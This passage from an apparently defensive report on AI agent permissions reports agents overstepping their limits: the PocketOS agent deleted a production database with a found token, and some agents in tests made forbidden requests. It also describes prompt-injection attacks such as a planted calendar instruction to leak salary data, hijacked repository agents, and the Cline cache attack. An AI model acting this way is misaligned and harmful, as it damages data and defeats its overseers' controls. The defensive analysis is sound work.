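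The factor F depends on whether a resource controls approvals or gives direct access, and on whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or both. In Parisel's table, F is 1.00 for a resource with no label, 1.35 for an approval point that affects either confidentiality or integrity, 1.75 for direct access that affects one of them, and 2.00 for direct access that affects both. A resource also inherits the labels of every level above it, and the factor for a pair of resources is the larger of their two factors.

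Two resources in the same project, with a factor of 1.35, are at distance 1.35 × 2^-5, or about 0.042. Two resources that meet only at the company root, with a factor of 1.75, are at distance 1.75 × 2^-1, or 0.875. The second distance is about 21 times the first, mostly because the resources meet higher in the tree.

| Lowest shared level | D | Distance with the smallest factor | Distance with the largest factor |
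|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Division | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Project | 2 | 0.031 | 0.063 |

The ranges in the table do not overlap because Parisel designed the model so that each extra level of depth divides the distance by four, while sensitivity can at most double it. Sensitivity therefore changes the order of pairs that meet at the same depth but never moves a pair past one that meets higher up. An agent that can act on two distant resources spans parts of the company that its designers probably meant to keep apart, so the distance is a reasonable first filter.

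### How one agent's reach grows through others

The second part of Parisel's model is an influence graph, in which each agent is a point and an arrow from one agent to another means that the first might influence the second. An arrow requires that the two agents meet and that their influence potential reaches a threshold the organisation chooses. Agents meet when the first can write something the second can read, or when the two can message each other. Messaging counts in both directions because a reply can also carry an injected instruction. When agents meet through a shared resource, their influence potential is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. When they meet by messaging, it is the largest distance between any resource the first can act on and any resource the second can act on.

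Suppose the shop has three agents. Its support, engineering and finance divisions each have one project, so resources in different divisions share only the company root.

| Agent | Can write | Can read |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Triage notes (support) | Customer tickets (support) |
| Coding agent | Release queue (engineering) | Triage notes (support), source code (engineering) |
| Release agent | Nothing | Release queue (engineering), payment records (finance) |

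In this example, the source code has a factor of 1.35, the payment records 1.75 and everything else 1.00. The triage and coding agents share the triage notes. The greatest distance between what the triage agent writes and what the coding agent reads, from the notes to the source code, is 0.5 × 1.35 = 0.675. The coding and release agents share the release queue, and the corresponding distance, from the queue to the payment records, is 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875. Both distances exceed the threshold of 0.6, so both arrows appear, and a path runs from the triage agent through the coding agent to the release agent.

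Parisel then adds together the permissions of every agent along such a path. He calls the total the first agent's effective autonomy, though it describes access. The triage agent's own permissions cover only the tickets and the notes, a distance of 0.031. Its effective autonomy also covers the payment records, which raises the distance to 0.875. Customers write the tickets, so an instruction planted in one could pass through the triage notes and then the release queue to an agent that can read payment records.

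A system passes Parisel's test if each agent's effective reach stays within a distance budget, every arrow is on a list of permitted influences, and no pair of agents forms a forbidden combination. With a budget of 0.5, the coding and release agents fail on their own permissions, and the triage agent fails only because of the other two.

The forbidden combinations include the gatekeeping cases, in which an approving agent can influence the agent whose access it approves, or an agent seeking access can influence its approver. Parisel illustrates the second case with an invented company, where a requesting agent writes to a queue of evidence that the approving agent reads. The model flags the pair even though both agents are well within their budget. Another rule flags influence that brings together areas the company has decided to keep separate, such as production and financial controls.

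### What the numbers leave out

Raising the threshold can hide a real path. If the shop raises it from 0.6 to 0.7, the arrow from the triage agent to the coding agent disappears, and the triage agent's reach falls back to 0.031. No permission has changed, and the planted instruction could still travel the same route. If the shop then raises the source code's factor from 1.35 to 1.50, the influence potential becomes 0.75 and the arrow returns. Parisel treats both numbers as policy choices and asks organisations to record their reasons for the threshold. In his own example, the threshold is 0.21875, exactly the influence potential of the two agents in the approval case, so a threshold of 0.22 would remove the warning.

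The model is most likely to miss paths within a single project. In Cline's case, the cache and the publishing secrets belonged to the same repository. If the tree places them in one project, the distance between them cannot exceed 0.063, far below the threshold in Parisel's example. The nightly release was also an ordinary scripted job, which the influence graph would leave out because it contains only agents. The model would probably have missed this attack unless someone had added the release job to the graph and set a very low threshold.

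A cautious organisation can set the threshold to zero, which keeps every meeting between agents, and use the distances only to decide which meetings to examine first. Fifty agents with 200 permissions each need at most 98 million comparisons, which is little work for a computer. People will spend far longer labelling the resources and checking the arrows.

The warnings do need checking, because a path in the graph is not evidence that harm will follow. In the shop, the graph shows that the coding agent reads triage notes and writes to the release queue, but not whether the notes affect what it writes. The model also leaves out timing and conditional approvals, so an arrow remains even if a person reviews every item in the release queue. Parisel leaves the precision of the warnings to future work, and nobody yet knows how many would be false alarms in a real company.

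The distance also measures position in the tree, not the severity of an operation. Reading a database and deleting it are actions on the same resource, so the distance between them is zero. The labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so an outage adds nothing to the score. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the organisation instead gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1 and each agent a budget that its actions use up. An agent's blast radius is then the set of resources it can reach whose weight fits within its remaining budget. The weights can reflect how much harm losing a resource would cause, but someone still has to choose them.

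Several things therefore have to be added to the inventory by hand. Each permission needs a note of the worst operation it allows and whether anyone could undo it. The graph should include scripted jobs alongside the agents, and shared caches and runners among the resources. Agents run by other companies also need entries. One practitioner in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* worried that a third party's agent might have access to a fourth or fifth party without authorisation, and that access would not appear in any internal permission list.

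Backups need the most attention because the model understates the risk to them. A backup stored in the same project as its database is very close to it in the tree, so an agent that can delete both gets a low score. Yet that closeness makes the loss permanent, as PocketOS feared when its newest backups seemed to have been deleted along with the volume. For every important data store, the inventory should name a copy that none of the agent's credentials can delete, or record that no such copy exists.

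## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

Once an inventory lists what an agent could do, the organisation has to decide which of those actions the agent may take without asking anyone. One decision for the whole agent works badly, because the checkout agent could both read a log and release code to every customer in a single session. A setting strict enough to stop the release would also interrupt the agent whenever it read a log, and loosening the setting to avoid those interruptions would let the release through.

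Grading each tool is still too coarse. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries* contrasts editing a README file, which describes a project, with editing the files that define the project's workflows. An agent can make both edits with the same tool and permission, but the workflow edit affects the whole pipeline. A grade therefore has to cover both the action and its object, so deleting a test database and deleting the production database need separate grades.

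### Questions for grading an action

Five questions cover most of what matters:

- Can anyone undo the action, and for how long?
- How many systems or people does it touch?
- Could it expose a password, a key or private data?
- Does it weaken logging or access rules?
- How soon would somebody notice a mistake?

The answers affect one another. An undo window helps only if it is longer than the time people need to notice a mistake and respond. PocketOS's customers were missing their bookings by the next morning, so a 48-hour window would have been long enough. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for more than two months, which is longer than most undo windows.

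Deleting a log may break nothing, but it makes every other mistake harder to find. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want a person to review any request to delete logs or audit records before it is carried out. Actions that only read data also need to be graded by risk. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that reading sensitive data may change nothing in a system, but nobody can reliably undo a disclosure.

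One action can also trigger others, so an action's grade should cover everything that follows automatically. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. If the shop's pipeline releases every merged change, a merge needs the same grade as a production release.

The agencies would also grade actions by how likely they are to go wrong. Until an organisation has records of its own agent's failures, it is safer to grade by consequences alone.

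### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for calling an action fully restorable. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting a public message that people have already read doesn't meet the third condition, because they still know what it said.

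The PocketOS deletion fails two of these conditions even though the data was recovered. Only Railway could restore it, and the loss had already disrupted car rentals.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a default for each. If an action has not been assigned a class, they put it in the strictest one unless a trusted description of the tool supports a less strict one.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested default |
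|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Act, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask every time |
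| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as with a disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act alone, though a person may authorise it |

Undoing an agent's action can destroy work that other people did afterwards. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a file followed by a colleague's edit, then tried to reverse only the agent's. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. A merge kept that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had added later. The database then matched its original state, so a simple check would have passed.

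Whether an action can be undone also depends on the environment. When the researchers closed and reopened a tab with unsaved text in a plain web form, Chromium and Firefox restored the text, but the version of Safari they tested did not. An organisation should therefore count an action as reversible only after someone has undone it in the environment where the agent will work.

Two careful people may rate the same action differently. Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI. The resulting ratings matched the draft in 75 cases and were stricter in 67. Some differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider would see the change and who could carry out the recovery. Writing those assumptions beside each rating lets a later reviewer check them.

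Refusing every action that lacks a reliable undo can make an agent worse at its tasks. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a gate that looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse a proposed action, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. They tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, with the largest gains among weaker models at the airline. In retail, the score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

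These scores show how much the gate reduces task success, but not how much harm it prevents. If a customer wants an irreversible change, the agent should ask for approval instead of refusing.

### Levels of autonomy

A person and an agent can share work in several ways besides *asking* and *acting alone*. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes five levels, each named after the user's role. In the checkout task, they would work as follows.

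The developer can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the work, and the agent helps on request, perhaps by suggesting a line of code. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the fix. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a credential or reaches an action that requires consent. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency stop, but has no other control.

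The essay treats the autonomy level as the designer's choice, separate from the model's capability and tools. It assigns one level to an agent in a given setting, but the roles work equally well as labels for single actions. For example, the same developer can be an observer while the agent reads logs and an approver before it releases code.

The essay leaves open how an agent could reliably recognise a consequential action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need consent, and never the agent. Microsoft's sample pipeline falls short of this because the agent rates the risk of its own plan, and the pipeline carries out any plan rated "low" without approval. A mistaken or hijacked agent could rate anything "low". A script outside the model should instead set the rating from the files the plan would change.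 Microsoft's rule of treating the workflow, infrastructure and security folders as high risk by default is a good starting point for that script.

### The AWS matrix and the objection to it

Security teams often want a single autonomy level for the whole agent, because it tells them which controls to buy and build. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* defines four levels, called scopes, and illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1 the agent checks calendars and reports free times. In Scope 2 it proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user agrees. In Scope 3 the user asks for a meeting and the agent books the best slot without checking back. In Scope 4 the agent reads a summary of an earlier meeting, sees that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the meeting without being asked.

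AWS defines two properties behind these scopes. "Agency" is what an agent is able and permitted to do, which is close to access, and "autonomy" is how independently it acts. AWS says an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. But its table raises both together, from none to limited, high and full, so such an agent doesn't clearly fit any scope.

Huang (2025) objected to this in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published on the Cloud Security Alliance's website. He gives the example of an agent that monitors payments for fraud around the clock. It starts its own investigations, which sounds like Scope 4, but it can only read and raise alerts, which sounds like Scope 1. He proposes a nine-cell grid that plots access (read-only, write-only or read/write) against independence (low, medium or high).

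Huang's grid rates access and independence separately, but his scoring method loses that distinction by giving each a value from 1 to 3 and multiplying them. The fraud agent scores 3 (1 × 3), and so does an agent that can read and write but needs approval for nearly everything (3 × 1), although Huang argues that such agents pose fundamentally different risks. The grid also counts both commenting on an issue and deleting a database as "write" access. Huang also describes an agent that changes test systems freely but needs approval in production, which the grid can only rate as "medium" independence.

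The matrix and the grid can help a team plan its controls, but they don't determine whether a particular action should go ahead. For that decision, separate AWS guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts individual actions into those an agent takes alone, those it takes while notifying an operator, and those that need approval. A gateway outside the agent enforces these categories.

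### The Agents Rule of Two

These schemes say little about what an agent has just read, which matters a great deal for prompt injection. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) concerns exactly this. It allows an unattended agent no more than two of three properties within one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

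An agent needs supervision if, in one session, it must process untrusted input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and be able to change state or communicate externally. Either a person must approve its actions or there must be another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, if it has no private mail to forward, or if a person checks each message before it goes out.

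Suppose the shop has an agent that reads issues from the public, labels them and posts replies, inside a workflow that also holds the repository's secrets. Anyone can write an issue, the secrets are sensitive, and a public reply could leak them. The agent has all three properties, so it should not run unattended. *The Coding Agent Autonomy Curve* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, reports that crafted issues and pull request titles could hijack repository agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The shop could accept issues only from staff, but then the agent would have little to do. Running it in a job without secrets would limit the agent less, because labelling an issue doesn't require any.

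A reviewer applying Meta's rule could easily have approved the agent at Cline, which seemed only to take untrusted input and be able to change things. The agent breaks the rule only if "access" includes the secrets an attacker could reach through the shared cache.

The rule gives no protection when there is no attacker. If the uptime agent that disables security updates worked entirely from the company's own measurements, it would have only two of the properties and would pass. The PocketOS agent would probably have passed too, since neither published account mentions any text from an outsider.

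Meta gives an internal coding agent as one example of an acceptable design. The agent can change production systems with few human interventions, provided that filters keep untrusted text away from it. The PocketOS agent had roughly the same combination of properties. Meta says the rule does not cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that breaks the rule should not run unattended, but meeting the rule is no reason to let an agent act alone.

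The rule also implies that an action's grade can change during a session. Fetching a web page becomes riskier once an agent has read private data, because the address it requests can carry that data out. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard for this on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. They could identify the harmful action in 29 of the successful attacks. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a simple rule of asking before every write would have caught 18. The guard would have caught the other 11 because it treated web requests as possible leaks.

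Across 1,209 harmless runs, the simple rule required 1,895 requests for approval, and the guard added only nine. But both rules interrupted runs often. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished under the guard without a request.

### Low-risk tasks only, or much more

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but many vendors and users allow agents to do far more.

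The agencies have a good case for restricting agents' tasks, because doing so limits the harm even when nobody knows how often an agent fails. They write partly for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, where a failure harms people who had no say in using an agent. They also warn that current evaluations can miss critical problems and that agents may behave differently under test, so an organisation cannot easily check whether its agent is ready for riskier work. That summer's incidents support the agencies' case. AISI and Anthropic know far more about agents than most companies do, yet both found agents in their own evaluations acting on outsiders' systems.

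In practice, however, agents are being given more autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that Claude Code was working for longer without intervention. Cursor says its checker needs to review only a small share of its agent's actions, because permitted-command lists and sandboxes already cover many commands. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) reports productivity gains for customers and Anthropic's own staff, but also notes that less oversight gives agents more room to misread what users want.

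AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* goes further, stating that the benefits "clearly outweigh the risks in many domains" and citing rapid adoption as confirmation. Adoption shows that organisations expect a benefit, but it does not measure the risk. AWS also sells the infrastructure that agents run on.

AWS argues more convincingly that fixed controls outside the model limit the damage a mistake can do, however important the task. It adds that people who must approve everything start to approve by reflex. OpenAI's example of such controls is a coding agent that, like GitHub's, can open a draft pull request but cannot merge it. If hidden text hijacks the agent, the agent may waste time or propose a harmful change, but the damage stops before production.

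Waiting for approval can also cause harm. Huang describes a security agent that isolates machines and suspends accounts during an attack, when a delay might let the attacker finish.

The agencies and vendors disagree partly because the agencies rate the risk of whole tasks, while the vendors' controls apply to individual actions. Fixing the checkout is a high-risk task if the agent also releases the fix, but most of the actions involved are low-risk, and a person can approve the release. In their guidance, the agencies ask for a person's approval before high-impact actions, which suggests that they would let agents work on tasks that include such actions.

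Dividing a task does not help with sensitive data, because reading a customer's records is sensitive even if the agent changes nothing. The agencies have the stronger case here, since a disclosure cannot be undone. For changes to systems, the vendors are right that an agent can safely take limited actions in an important system, but only if the organisation has made its inventory and tested the limits. An organisation that hasn't done both should follow the agencies' advice as written.

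### A decision for each action

The table applies these questions to the shop's coding agent. "Alone within limits" means an enforcement point checks the limits. "After approval" means a person approves that particular action. "Never" means the agent has no credential for the action, so only a person can do it. The decisions are judgements about an invented shop, and another business could reasonably change some of them.

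| Action | Undoing it | Other concerns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log stripped of secrets and personal data | Nothing to undo | The stripping may miss something | Alone |
| Correct documentation on its own branch | Easy, because the history keeps the old text | Affects hardly anyone | Alone |
| Edit checkout code on its own branch and open a draft pull request | Easy until someone merges it | Tests will run the new code | Alone within limits: one branch, no secrets in the test job |
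| Delete a test database it created | The data is gone, but rebuilding is quick | It may choose the wrong database | Alone within limits: staging only, and only databases labelled with this job |
| Read customer orders to trace a fault | Nobody can undo a leak | A leak may go unnoticed | After approval, with personal details masked |
| Edit a workflow file | Easy, but a leaked secret stays leaked | The new file may run with the pipeline's secrets | After approval, before any job runs the file |
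| Email customers about a fault | Nobody can recall the message | May reach thousands of people | After approval |
| Release code to production | Often quick, but lost sales stay lost | Affects every customer | After approval |
| Delete audit logs | Possible only from a separate copy | Hides other mistakes | Never |
| Widen its own permissions | Easy to revoke, but whatever it did meanwhile remains | Makes every other limit unreliable | Never |
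| Delete the production database | Possible only from a backup the agent cannot reach | Stops the whole shop | Never |

The limit on test databases must rely on a label that the platform sets and checks, because an agent can guess wrong about the environment, as the PocketOS agent said it had.

Two of the "never" decisions are stricter than published guidance. The agencies would let an agent delete logs once a person has approved the request, and Waghmare and Sufi would let a person authorise an irreversible action. The shop will rarely need to do either, so it loses little by leaving both to staff. One careless approval, however, could destroy the evidence of an attack or all the shop's orders. The same reasoning doesn't apply to production releases, which a busy shop may make every day.

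The table assumes that the agent has read nothing from strangers. If the developer assigns it an issue that a customer wrote, the session contains untrusted input, and the agent can already change code. Approving access to customer orders in the same session would give the agent all three of Meta's properties if the orders still contain anything private, even with names masked. The developer should then either start a fresh session without the customer's text or also approve each later change and outside message.

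The shop can sometimes loosen a restriction by making the action easier to undo. If its provider delayed every deletion by 48 hours, as Railway now does, and the agent could not shorten the delay, the shop could move deleting the production database from "never" to "after approval". The agent should still need approval, because the checkout could be down until someone cancelled the deletion.

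## Restricting permissions in repositories, cloud accounts and deployment pipelines

The shop has decided that its coding agent may edit code on its own branch, needs approval to release, and may never delete the production database. These decisions have no effect until somebody turns them into permissions that a component outside the model enforces. The reason Surapani and colleagues give is that training rewards results a developer can measure, and agents sometimes learn to get the result in a way that defeats its purpose. A limit that exists only inside the model can fail in the same way.

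### How an enforcement point refuses a call

Surapani and colleagues trace a hypothetical attack. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction for the assistant to send the user's salary information to an outside address.

Before the assistant starts, the system records that the task allows only reading this week's calendar. The assistant requests the calendar, and the enforcement point allows the call. When the invitations come back, the system labels their text as untrusted. The model follows the planted sentence and proposes to look up the user's salary in the HR system. The enforcement point refuses this call because the task's permissions don't include the HR system.

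The model then proposes sending the email. The enforcement point refuses again, because the task includes no permission to send anything and because untrusted text prompted the call. It logs each refusal with the rule it applied. The user can confirm the refusal or allow the call once.

These refusals depend on where the call goes and where its contents came from, so no step had to detect that the sentence was an attack. A filter that looks for suspicious wording, by contrast, can fail when the attacker rewords the request.

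What a check can block depends on where it runs. A check at the email service would receive only a valid token and an outside recipient, so it would have to block all outside email or let this message through. A check in the software that runs the agent has the history it needs to decide, but a sub-agent could bypass it by calling the email tool directly. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points. The shop's most important limits belong with the code host and the cloud provider, because every change has to pass through them.

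### Written rules compared with an enforced gate

Many teams write their limits in a rules file instead, a page of instructions that a coding agent reads when it opens a repository. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared such a file with an enforced gate. Three agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) worked in small repositories, each of which contained one of four temptations:

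- a forbidden route to a service, after the approved route had refused the request;
- a destructive shortcut;
- a planted instruction to send an access token to another address;
- a recommendation to install an invented software package.

Each agent faced each temptation in five repositories, under three conditions: no file, a rules file of about 300 words, and a neutral file of similar length. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts. For the first three temptations, the agent's requests to a simulated service went through a gate, a simple filter that used a fixed list of forbidden requests and no model.

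The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests it received. OpenCode made all of them, in five of the 90 gated runs. Three of those runs were without the rules file and two were with it. Seven of the requests came from one of the runs with the rules file.

Dhuri had predicted that the rules file would reduce each of the four kinds of violation, but the study could not confirm or reject any of these predictions. It had only 15 runs per condition for each temptation, fewer than the 20 its plan required. Three of the temptations had a gate, but a script error put all their runs with the rules file or no file behind it. The only ungated runs for those three used the neutral file, and forbidden requests reached the service in seven of those 45 runs. The package temptation never had a gate, but no agent gave in to it in the 30 runs with the rules file or no file. The study therefore cannot show whether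 written rules restrain an agent when no gate is present.

One result suggests that written rules can help. OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs of the destructive test without the file. When the test included the file, which prohibited using credentials the agent had not been given, no found token reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt. Five runs are too few to establish an effect, but the PocketOS agent also made the mistake of using a token it had found.

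The file also lowered one agent's score in a separate set of ordinary coding tasks. One rule required certain requests to carry a unique key, so that a repeated payment would not go through twice. Another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI applied the key rule to parts of the program the task had not mentioned, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents' scores, including that of Google's Gemini CLI, changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri's main test could not show whether the file reduced bugs, because all 31 suspected bugs were false alarms.

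The gate's perfect record is unsurprising because every forbidden request was on its list. Dhuri acknowledges that such a gate cannot enforce a boundary that nobody can write down in advance. The results are more useful as evidence that agents sometimes attempt forbidden requests, and that one agent can read a sentence differently from three others. A team should reserve its rules file for coding preferences and enforce its limits with a gate.

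### Repositories

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that uses one of GitHub's older personal tokens. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access, but it needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A GitHub App, which is an identity for a program instead of a person, is the better choice because it can get tokens that expire after an hour and work only on named repositories with named permissions.

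GitHub's agent has a separate identity and, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, can reach only the repository it is working in. It can't directly run git commands such as a push. GitHub also limits the agent's credentials to simple pushes, so a hijacked model has fewer ways to misuse them.

The default branch also needs protection, so that it accepts changes only through a pull request with the required tests and approvals. GitHub applies a repository's branch rules to its own agent too. Until April 2026, the agent could not sign its commits, so it could not work in repositories that required signed commits. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that it can now sign them. Exempting the agent from the rule would also have let it work in those repositories, but they would then have accepted its unsigned commits. Teams that build their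 own agents should likewise keep them off the list of users and apps that may bypass branch rules.

If an agent opens a pull request under its own identity, the developer who instructed it looks like an independent reviewer and could get the change into the product without a second person reading it. GitHub prevents this for its own agent by not letting the person who requested the work approve the pull request, but a team that builds its own agent has to add an equivalent rule.

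The shop also decided that a person must approve any edit to a workflow file before a job runs it. The simplest way to enforce this is to deny the agent permission to edit those files. The agent can post its proposed edit as a comment, and a person can commit it. GitHub has a separate App permission for workflow files, which can only be set to "read" in Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents inside pipelines. The agent can still change the tests that a workflow runs, so the test job must not have access to any secrets.

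### Cloud accounts

A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it. Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe their company's platform, which creates a new identity for each running agent and deletes it when the agent stops. The platform gives passwords and keys to the separate containers that run the agent's tools, so the model never handles them. The design is reasonable to copy, but they report no security tests to show that it works. Expiry also does not prevent fast mistakes, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

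The credential's permissions therefore matter more than its lifetime. For infrastructure as code, the shop should have one role for planning changes and another for applying them. The agent's job uses the planning role, which can inspect the existing servers and databases but not alter them. Terraform can save the plan to a file, and after a person approves it, a release job with the applying role can carry out exactly that plan.

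A planning role can still expose secrets. Terraform's record of existing infrastructure often contains passwords, and a configuration file can make Terraform run other programs during planning. AWS classifies fetching a stored password as a "Read" action, so limiting the role to reads does not protect passwords. The role's permissions should therefore exclude stored secrets and customer data, and the planning job should have little or no internet access.

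Production should have its own cloud account, so that a role in the staging account cannot access production unless somebody has configured production to trust it. PocketOS's token worked on everything in its account. If staging and production had been in different accounts, a token like that could have damaged production only if somebody had created it in the production account.

An organisation can block actions across whole accounts, and no role in those accounts can override the block. AWS calls the rules that do this service control policies. The shop could use one to stop anyone in the production account, including its administrators, from deleting backups or switching off audit logs. These policies do not restrict the management account, where the organisation sets them, so no agent or pipeline should hold a credential there.

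Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon Bedrock Agents, AWS's service for running agents, and found that every call passes through AWS's permission check, which gives real protection. But when one agent calls another, the second can do whatever its own role permits, even if the user delegated much less. Each sub-agent therefore needs its own role with narrow permissions.

### Deployment pipelines

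A pipeline job is a risky place to run an agent because, by default, everything in the job can read the same secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how Agentic Workflows separates the agent from those secrets. GitHub designed the system assuming that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't.

The agent runs in its own container, behind a firewall that allows connections only to listed destinations. Even the API key for the language model stays outside the container, in a proxy that adds it to each request. The agent can read the repository, but it can't open issues or pull requests directly and can only place requests for them in a queue.

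After the agent has stopped, ordinary code that uses no model checks the queue of requested changes. It discards any type of change the workflow's author did not permit, limits the number of each type, and removes secrets and unwanted links from the text. A separate step then makes the remaining changes. A hijacked agent could still request something harmful, but it could not use the write credential itself or get past the check with persuasive text.

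This arrangement suits jobs that read text from outsiders, such as the one that sorted issues at Cline. GitHub already applies the same caution to code from outsiders. When someone proposes a change from their own copy of a repository, the resulting job gets read-only permissions by default.

The pipeline's release job should hold the permission to release. In the shop, the production role's conditions should require the default branch and the production environment, so that a job on the agent's branch cannot assume the role. The release job should also ignore any cache that an agent's job can write to, because the attack on Cline went through such a cache.

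The GitHub permission "id-token: write" is easy to misjudge. It lets a job request a short-lived token, which the job exchanges for a cloud role. The permission does not let the job change the repository, as GitHub's documentation says, but if the role's conditions are loose, the job may be able to change production. GitHub's tool displays a reminder to check those conditions but does not block the workflow, so somebody has to read the cloud role before granting the permission.

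### Fitting permissions to the task

The controls so far mostly limit which resources an agent can access. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels of least privilege that can narrow its permissions further, and the table applies them to the checkout repair.

| Where to narrow | Limit for the checkout agent | What this limit alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tools it can see | A file editor and a test runner, but no email tool | Misuse of the editor |
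| Each call | No pushing while it is still diagnosing the fault | A push to the wrong branch |
| The call's arguments | Its own branch, and no workflow files | Harmful code on the right branch |
| Data returned | Error messages without customers' names | Misuse of the data it does need |
| Delegation | A sub-agent that reads documentation cannot push | Mistakes by the main agent |

Limits on arguments usually give the most protection for the effort, because ordinary code can check a branch name or a file path. Judging whether the current step needs a particular tool is harder, since it depends on what the agent is trying to do. Even all five limits together can miss a harmful combination of actions. For example, reading a private file and sending an email may each be acceptable alone but harmful in sequence.

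*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses such combinations with a system called SEAgent. It labels each agent, tool and database, tracks how information moves between them, and uses fixed rules to decide whether to allow a call, block it or ask the user. No attack succeeded in the paper's benchmark tests, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. However, the design assumes that an agent exceeds its task only when an attacker's text causes it to. The PocketOS agent exceeded its task without an attacker, so these results provide little evidence about overeager agents.

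Fixed tiers are much simpler to run. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, assigns each agent to one of five:

| Tier | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Search and read files |
| Scribe | Also write, but only within declared folders |
| Operations | Use a command line for git, testing and deployment |
| Specialist | Use a command line for coding and analysis |
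| Orchestrator | Use any tool |

The software refuses to install an agent whose tools do not match its tier. This catches careless configurations early, but enforcement during a session depends on the coding tool. Madatha reports that Claude Code rejects tools outside an agent's declared list, while Codex, Windsurf and others do little or nothing to enforce the list. A tier also stays the same throughout a task, so an operations agent has a command line even while it is only reading logs.

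### Permissions that expand and contract

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent borrows extra permissions and pays for them by the minute. The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most it may borrow without a policy change. A ceiling above both defines combinations of permissions that the system refuses at any price. In their example, the ceiling includes the combination of all three elements in Meta's Agents Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate externally.

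Each borrowed permission has a weight, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The cost per minute is

s × the sum of (h × w)

where w is a permission's weight and h is a surcharge for repeated requests. The surcharge starts at 1, rises with each recent request, including refused ones, and fades over time. The multiplier s depends on how many of the three risky properties the session has already acquired. It is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. The system refuses a third property outright.

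Each loan draws on the agent's budget, which refills slowly. In the example, loans last up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing, but they end early if the agent returns them or the budget runs out. The system shows the agent in advance how much of the budget each loan would use, so it can choose a way to do the task that uses less.

In the worked example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has already read public issues, so it has one risky property, and reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds a second property, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or about 14 with the surcharge. The agent reads for six minutes, borrows write access for another six, and then returns both permissions. This uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the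 start would have used 240.

In a second example, a planted instruction tells an agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository a minute, and the rising surcharge stops it after eight repositories. The owner receives a single request covering 22 private repositories, which looks odd for a job meant to summarise issues. When the agent tries to open a public pull request, the ceiling blocks it. The ceiling also blocks a second attempt after the private access has ended, because the session may still contain what the agent read.

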